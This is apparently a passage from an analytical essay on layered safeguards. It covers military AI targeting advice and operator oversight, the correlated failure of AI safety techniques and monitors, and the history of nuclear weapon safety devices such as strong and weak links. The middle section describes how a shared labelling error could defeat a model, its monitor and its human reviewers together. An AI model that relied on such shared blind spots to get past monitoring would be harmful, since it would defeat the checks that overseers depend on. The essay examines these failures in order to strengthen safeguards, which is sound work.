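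In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested that expectation by running the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample of similar age who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

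The study suggests that training can make people harder to mislead, which offers some hope for human approval as a safeguard. But it cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups. The cadets had volunteered, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. None of them had spent months operating the weapon in question without seeing it fail.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and the public rejected correct advice in 44% to 45% of trials, and they conclude that distrust of good advice was much more common than trust in bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because of how they seem to have counted trials. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,560 trials with AI advice. They count 1,592, and they count 516 for the cadets, compared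 with 524 by the same calculation. Their totals are so close to these estimates that they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept the answer would have counted as rejecting correct advice.

A more relevant result for layered safeguards is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they believed the adviser was extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they believed it was still in testing. The recommendation was random under both descriptions, so the reassuring label made people more willing to follow advice that was no better. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it would be one only if the description were accurate.

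A real operator would face the same problem with a fault that the testers had overlooked, because the tests would reassure the operator and make them less likely to catch it. Under MIL-STD-882E, the operator's presence may also be why the software received less analysis. Each safeguard would then be weaker partly because of the other, which is overcompensation in both directions.

Participants also had two advantages over many weapon operators. They saw the aircraft itself, and they committed to an answer before hearing the AI's. The Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado saw a missile symbol on a screen and had about a minute to decide. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. A supervisor who must notice that something is wrong and abort an attack faces mainly this kind of error. Adding another supervisor may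 not help much, since pairs who shared a monitoring task have caught no more failures than people working alone.

### From approval to monitoring

American targeting doctrine may move in that direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision describes current practice, in which a human initiates actions, and future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

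When a weapon needs an operator's approval to fire, a distracted operator prevents the shot. If the operator's role changed to monitoring only, the same distraction would let the shot go ahead.

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The operator is distracted 5% of the time, and otherwise stops 80% of the wrong attacks and none of the right ones. The table compares the two arrangements. The last row assumes that a faster pace leaves the operator time to stop only 40% of the wrong attacks.

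| Arrangement | Wrong attacks | Real targets not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Operator must approve | 19 | 495 |
| Operator monitors and can stop the attack | 24 | 0 |
| Operator monitors at a faster pace | 62 | 0 |

Distraction accounts for only five extra wrong attacks, and in return the force attacks 495 real targets it would otherwise have missed. A commander under missile attack might accept that exchange. The faster pace does far more harm, and speed is one of the main reasons for the change. Under the revised doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing, and to raise the tempo of operations. For monitoring to work as a backup, the force must attack no faster than operators can examine the targets, at least when those targets could be civilian or friendly.

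### When AI safety methods fail together

Designers could rely less on operators if automated safeguards caught the errors. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined this idea in a 2025 paper, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Many AI safety researchers propose using several techniques at once because they accept that no single one can guarantee that an AI system behaves as intended. Dung and Mai point out that this works only to the extent that the techniques fail under different conditions. They compared seven techniques against seven ways of failing to see where the failures overlap.

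The paper concerns advanced AI in general and does not estimate how often any technique fails. Weapon designers could still use its method by listing the safeguards down one side of a table and the possible causes of failure along the top, then looking for a cause that affects nearly every safeguard.

A labelling mistake in the training pictures could be such a cause. Suppose someone labels a type of ambulance as a military truck, and the model learns the mistake. If the test pictures come from the same collection, the tests mark the model's wrong answer as correct. A monitor trained on that collection agrees with the model, and a reviewer sees excellent test results. The operator then sees a truck symbol with high confidence. Five safeguards have failed because of one labelling error, and an engineer who inspected each of them separately would not detect a malfunction.

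Using a different model as the monitor would help only somewhat, since separately developed AI models often make the same mistakes. It would help more to test the system with pictures that another team collected and labelled, or to check its targets against a list of hospital vehicles and their positions.

Shared software is another possible common cause of failure. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. As a safeguard, it treats code written by AI as unverified and requires a human to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions. It also directs the department's organisations to reuse existing software before they write or buy more. Reuse saves money, and well-used software may contain fewer faults. But if a weapon and its monitor use the same component, one fault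 in that component can affect both. A safety engineer may need to insist on a second version of that component, even if reuse is sensible everywhere else.

### Fewer repeated reviews

The Pentagon has also decided that some of its safeguards are unnecessary duplicates. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to field counter-drone systems faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, one military service may no longer repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Vincent (2026) reported in November that Hegseth had issued a corrected version, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

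The value of a repeated review depends on what the second reviewers look at. Suppose each review misses a tenth of serious faults. If three services review a system independently and share their findings, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all of them, compared with one in ten if they all rely on a single review. But if half of each review's misses come from a gap in test data that all three services use, three reviews still miss about 5% of faults. The two extra reviews then halve the number of missed faults instead of reducing it a hundredfold, and a new set of tests might achieve more in the same time.

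The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the equipment. This is reasonable, because a base without defences may lose people to drones while it waits for a third review. However, the memorandum requires a signed explanation for every refusal, sent to a central task force. If approving a request takes less effort than refusing it, reviewers who are unsure may approve it, and the safeguard would then stop fewer faulty systems.

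A shortage of specialists can weaken several layers at once. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October 2026 GAO report on ten military AI projects. Officials from six projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after fielding, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it.

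The division that helps teach those guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. If developers, reviewers and operators all depend on the same three people for advice, a question those people have no time to answer may remain open at every stage. The survey covers only ten projects, some at an early stage, so it does not show how common such gaps are.

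### The case for keeping imperfect layers

Even safeguards that share significant weaknesses can stop most errors. Suppose a weapon has four safeguards, and 20% of its dangerous errors have a cause that defeats all four. If each safeguard independently stops half of the other errors, together they stop 75% of all dangerous errors.

| Layers | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Three | 30% |
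| Four | 25% |
| Five of the same kind | 22.5% |
| Four, one of which also stops half of the errors with the shared cause | 15% |

Four independent layers would let through only 6.25% of errors, so a designer who assumed independence would underestimate the share that gets through by a factor of four. The layers still stop three errors out of four, and removing one would increase the errors that get through by a fifth. Adding a fifth layer of the same kind would help a little, but changing one of the existing four to use different information would help much more.

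Removing a layer is also risky because few people know what it has been catching. An inspector who finds a fault usually has someone correct it. If nobody records the fault, the inspection will look useless to a later official looking for savings. Before abolishing a review, an armed force could continue it for a year without letting it delay anything, and count the faults that only it found.

Sometimes the answer will be to remove a check. After the Minot flight, the Defense Science Board (2007) studied the underlying causes and made 16 recommendations. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that the Board reviewed the Air Force's progress three and a half years after the flight and recommended fewer inspections of nuclear bomber and missile units, evidently because it thought they could be safe with less inspection. But the 2007 case shows the danger of cutting the wrong check. An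 efficiency expert could easily have dismissed the inspection at Barksdale as a repetition of what four groups at Minot had already done.

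## Nuclear warheads and safety devices made to fail differently

The six nuclear warheads that left Minot by mistake in 2007 got past every human check at the base. If the bomber had crashed on the way to Barksdale, the safety devices inside the warheads would have been the main protection left. Such devices are the strongest case for adding safeguards to a weapon. After a series of accidents with older bombs, engineers designed them to fail in different circumstances from one another.

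### Two bombs over Goldsboro

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. H. D. Bickelman of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical parts, described the crash in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961). A leak in the right wing drained 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes, and the pilot lost control as he prepared to land. Five of the eight crew members survived, and they said the bomb switches had all been in the safe position when they bailed out.

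To use a Mark 39, the crew pulled out its safing pins with a lanyard and turned a switch inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm" by remote control. As the bomb left the aircraft, two rods slid out of it and started a small generator, which set off a battery and a timer. The bomb was supposed to explode when it hit the ground.

| Device | Purpose | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Hold the rods in until the crew pulls the lanyard | Came out | Came out |
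| Generator and low-voltage battery | Power the arming sequence | Operated | Operated |
| Timer | Give the bomber 42 seconds to get away | Ran its full time | Ran 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Supply the power to fire the detonators | Operated | Did not operate |
| Arm/safe switch | Block the sequence until the crew arms the bomb | Safe | Looked armed, but its contacts had never closed |
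| High-voltage safing switch | Keep the high voltage from the detonators | Safe | Destroyed on impact |

On the first bomb, the arm/safe switch and the high-voltage switch count as one safeguard for this accident, although the table seems to show that two switches prevented a nuclear explosion. The high-voltage switch got its operating current through the arm/safe switch, so it would also have closed if the arm/safe switch had been set to "arm".

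The second bomb was further from exploding, although the searchers who dug its switch out of the mud were alarmed to see it pointing to "arm". The impact had turned the indicator and broken the switch, and the bomb had hit the ground before its timer could start the high-voltage battery. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reproduces a 1987 Sandia history according to which this bomb's conventional explosive detonated. Bickelman's investigators had suspected that too, because of the crater, but when they recovered the parts they found that the explosive had not detonated.

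Experts at Sandia agreed on what had happened to the first bomb but not on how worrying it was. Bickelman wrote in 1961 that the safety features had behaved normally. Parker Jones, a Sandia supervisor, reviewed the accident in 1969 and was much less satisfied. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms. By his account, one did not work in the air and the breakup had defeated two, which left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch". In a later Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, an engineer says some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that all but one of its switches had operated.

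Jones had the better argument, because the remaining switch was not very reliable. A 28-volt signal could turn it, and 28 volts was an ordinary supply voltage on the aircraft. To guard against one person's carelessness, the crew had to set two separate cockpit controls to send that signal, but a short circuit between the cockpit and the bomb could have bypassed both. The engineers in the film also mention 30-some incidents in which such a switch had turned by accident. Nobody says how many of these switches were in service or for how long, so the incidents can't be used to calculate a probability for Goldsboro.

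The accident is also a good example of common-mode failure. The pins, the rods and the timer all responded to signs that the crew had released the bomb, and a bomb that falls out of an aircraft as it breaks up produces nearly the same signs. In 1958, three years earlier, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion negligible, partly because a weapon needed "four separate control mechanisms" to detonate. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes a 1958 briefing for President Eisenhower, which put the probability so low that "it approaches zero".

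A new switch was supposed to keep even the low-voltage battery off until the crew armed the bomb, but the Goldsboro bombs had not yet received it. A few weeks later, a B-52 crashed in California with two bombs that had the new switch. The battery in one of them came on anyway, probably because a short circuit had carried current around the switch. There was no nuclear explosion, but a better switch evidently wasn't enough if current could bypass it.

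### The standards of 1968

In 1968, after further crashes at Palomares in Spain and at Thule, the Pentagon set numerical limits for the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. In normal conditions, such as storage, transport and routine flight, the chance had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident, such as a crash or fire, it had to be below one in a million for each weapon involved.

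The National Security Archive summarises the standard as a yearly risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. For normal conditions, this is compatible with a one-in-a-billion chance of each weapon exploding during its life. If that life is ten years, the chance for 10,000 weapons is one in 100,000 over the ten years, or one in a million a year.

Engineers could not crash-test a million bombs to check whether they met the limit. They could instead multiply the failure rates of separate devices, as aircraft makers do, but only if no single cause could disable several of them, as the aircraft's breakup had at Goldsboro. The designers therefore had to build the weapon so that a shared cause of failure was unlikely.

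### Strong links and weak links

Sandia's engineers developed the new design in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and it began to enter service later in the 1970s. Its first element is a barrier around the detonators and their firing circuit that keeps out stray electricity, whether from a damaged cable, a battery or lightning. Sandia had recommended isolating detonators from energy sources as early as October 1961, according to the National Security Archive's (2022) account of an internal history by Sandia safety official William Stevens.

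A 1964 accident shows why isolation matters even when nobody is trying to use the weapon. During a check of a Minuteman missile's security electronics in South Dakota, someone repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse. This set off a small rocket, and the missile's 1.2-megaton warhead fell about 75 feet to the silo floor. The warhead's electrical parts did not operate. But engineers feared that static electricity from the crane could set something off during the recovery, so they kept the warhead electrically separate from the crane and raised it in a nylon cargo net.

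The barrier needs an opening for the firing energy, because a completely isolated warhead would not work. Two strong links block that opening. A strong link is a tough switch that stays open through crushing, shock and moderate heat, and closes only when it gets the right signal. The two links have different mechanisms and respond to different signals, so a manufacturing fault or a stray signal that defeats one should leave the other open. Typically, one link requires a deliberate human decision, and the other requires conditions that occur on the way to a target, such as the long acceleration of a missile launch, which a warhead falling down a silo does not experience.

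The signal that represents the human decision is a coded pattern. The old switch accepted 28 volts from any source, whereas a strong link needs a particular sequence of two kinds of pulse. A sequence of 24 pulses has 2²⁴ possible patterns, so stray current producing pulses at random would have about one chance in 16.8 million of matching the right one, and a single wrong pulse locks the link. Real faults aren't random, however. A vibrating contact might produce a steady alternation or a long run of identical pulses, so designers choose an irregular pattern that such faults are unlikely to produce. The pattern doesn't have to be secret, because it protects against accidents and separate locks protect against theft.

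The weak link, by contrast, is a part the weapon cannot fire without, such as a capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators. Engineers design it to fail early and permanently when it gets hot.

### A fuel fire

Suppose a bomber carrying such a weapon crashes on a runway and its fuel burns around the bomb. The table compares what happens to the newer design and to a bomb that relies on one arm/safe switch as the fire progresses.

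| What the fire does | Bomb with one arm/safe switch | Bomb with strong and weak links |
|---|---|---|
| Burns the insulation off cables, so that current reaches the arming wire | The switch may turn to "arm" | The current lacks the coded pattern, so the strong links stay open |
| Sets off the bomb's heat-activated batteries | Power may reach the firing circuit | The barrier and the strong links keep the power out |
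| Heats the firing circuit | Parts fail in an order that nobody can predict | The weak link fails, and the circuit can no longer fire the detonators |
| Destroys the remaining switches | Current may reach a circuit that still works | Current may get in, but the circuit is already dead |

With either design, the conventional explosive may still burn or go off, and another precaution then has to prevent a nuclear explosion. In a "one-point safe" weapon, an explosion that starts at a single point does not compress the nuclear material evenly enough for a nuclear yield. The blast can still kill people nearby and scatter plutonium.

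The design works because the weak link fails before the strong links. If the weak link fails after 20 minutes in the fire and the strong links hold for 45, then for the last 25 minutes the firing circuit is dead and the strong-link switches are still open. The danger is a fire that reverses this order, such as a jet of flame that heats the strong links while the weak link stays cool. Engineers therefore put the links close together so that they heat up at similar rates.

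Weak links are an exception to the usual advice about redundancy. Two hydraulic lines are safer far apart, because one explosion is then less likely to cut both. A weak link, however, has to be exposed to the same fire as the strong links, because it protects only if the danger that threatens them also makes it fail.

The design also means that engineers don't have to imagine every possible fire. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found that they could not predict when the older weapons would become dangerous in some accidents, or even show how unsafe a particular weapon was. With a weak link, engineers need to show only that it fails before the strong links across the full range of plausible fires. This argument is less complete for a crash that tears the barrier open before anything gets hot, because the weak link may still be intact. Safety then depends on the strong links or on the crash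 having also broken the firing circuit.

These safety devices make the weapon slightly harder to fire on purpose, as requiring two devices to work always does. If each strong link works 99.9% of the time when someone sends the right signal, the pair fails in about one launch in 500. That would be acceptable for most purposes, but in 1959 General Thomas Power, who led SAC, was already arguing for the need to balance safety against reliability and quick reaction.

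### Leveson's explanation and her warning

Nancy Leveson, who also took part in the 27-program experiment, considers the prevention of accidental nuclear explosions one of engineering's great successes. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she attributes it to simple mechanical parts that engineers could test and understand, and to three principles: isolation (the barrier around the detonators), incompatibility (the coded signal that ordinary current cannot reproduce) and inoperability (the weak link that leaves the weapon unable to fire).

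Only the two strong links provide redundancy, since each backs up the other. The other measures remove energy or disable the weapon, which fits Leveson's general preference for eliminating hazards over duplicating parts. The design also addresses much of Perrow's objection to complexity, because the added devices have few parts and few ways to affect one another. A strong link also does not become less reliable because it has a backup.

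Leveson fears that designers will replace such devices with complicated software. In her worst example, a Navy pilot on an exercise aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software switched to a live missile in a better position and fired it. Every part worked as its designers intended. A second dummy missile or a second computer running the same program would not have helped.

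She would prohibit AI in the control of nuclear weapons, because nobody can establish that it is trustworthy enough, and use as little software as possible wherever simpler hardware can do the job. She does praise the Space Shuttle's flight programs, which had very few errors because their developers worked unusually carefully. But software could undo the advantage of a coded signal. If a computer near the weapon stores the whole pattern, a fault can make it send the pattern by mistake, much as NORAD's equipment turned a test message into an attack warning.

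A similar problem arose with the Pershing II missile in the 1980s. The Army planned computerised launch exercises in which the countdown stopped one second before take-off. Stevens formally dissented because he feared that someone could misuse the system to launch a missile. An Army captain who had worked at Sandia proposed the solution, a separate device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal. The computer could then run the exercise without being able to launch the missile by itself.

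### Luck and resistance to reform

Sagan gives less credit to the system as a whole. In *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar, he reviewed *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents. Both men admire the Sandia engineers but argue that the armed forces often resisted the engineers' work and that luck helped prevent a disaster. Schlosser's main case is the explosion of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A repairman dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile's fuel tank. Hours later the missile blew up and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead landed 200 yards away without exploding.

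Stevens's history, as the National Security Archive summarises it, describes the resistance. In the early years, Sandia staff told Air Force officers that one device was a "goofproofer" that would protect against handlers' mistakes. The officers replied that they had no personnel who goofed off. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, wrote that seven air-delivered weapons needed to be retired or fitted with new safety devices, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. Sandia's staff then showed officials a board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing. Some were furious because they took it as a challenge to how they managed the arsenal.

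One reason for the delay was the good safety record. Because no weapon had exploded by accident, senior officials decided they could commission more studies and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones. This is overcompensation, except that past success, rather than an added safeguard, made officials less cautious. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney did not permanently ban the peacetime loading of the SRAM, a missile whose safety was in doubt, on alert bombers until 1990, 16 years after Fowler's letter. By then Sandia's directors had testified to Congress and the Washington Post had reported the problem.

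Leveson mentions Thule and Palomares as accidents in which the safety approach worked, but the bombs there, like those at Goldsboro and the warhead at Damascus, did not have the full set of newer devices. The best-known accidents therefore provide little evidence about how strong and weak links perform in a crash. They are better evidence for one-point safety, since the conventional explosive detonated in two bombs at Palomares and all four at Thule without a nuclear explosion.

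Some of the safety record since then must also come from a drop in the number of dangerous situations. SAC stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert in 1968, which ended the risk of a bomb falling from an aircraft on those flights. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of such changes from that of better devices.

### What zero explosions can prove

The Pentagon's official list has 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In many of the early accidents, the bomb did not contain its nuclear core, so it could not have produced one. Suppose a nuclear explosion was possible in 16 of the accidents. If the risk had been 25% in each, the chance of no nuclear explosion in all 16 would have been 1%, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. But if the risk had been 5% in each, the chance of no nuclear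 explosion would still have been 44%.

At the usual 95% confidence level, 16 harmless accidents rule out only a risk above about 17% per accident. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million harmless accidents. The safety record also cannot confirm the limit for normal conditions, which is one in a billion per weapon. If all of the roughly 70,000 warheads the United States has built had completed their lives without exploding, that would support a limit of only about one in 23,000 per weapon, some 43,000 times weaker.

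The case for the newer warheads therefore depends on tests of their parts and on physical reasons to expect a part to fail in a certain way. This is good evidence, much better than a short record without disasters, but it has limits. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), notes that analysts may leave a scenario off their list, and that links between components may become apparent only when an accident has badly damaged the weapon. Stevens, after some 30 years in the work, wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

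Civil aircraft have to meet a similar standard of one failure in a billion hours, and their safety record is very good. But Downer observes that failures happen more often than redundancy calculations predict, and his later work on aviation gives more of the credit for that record to long experience in service. Airlines fly similar designs for decades, investigators study the accidents, and manufacturers correct the faults and change the next design cautiously. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year reaches a billion hours in 20 years, so experience can eventually expose a mistaken calculation. Warhead designers get almost no such experience and have to rely on analysis much more than aircraft makers do, which is a strong reason to keep the devices simple enough to analyse.
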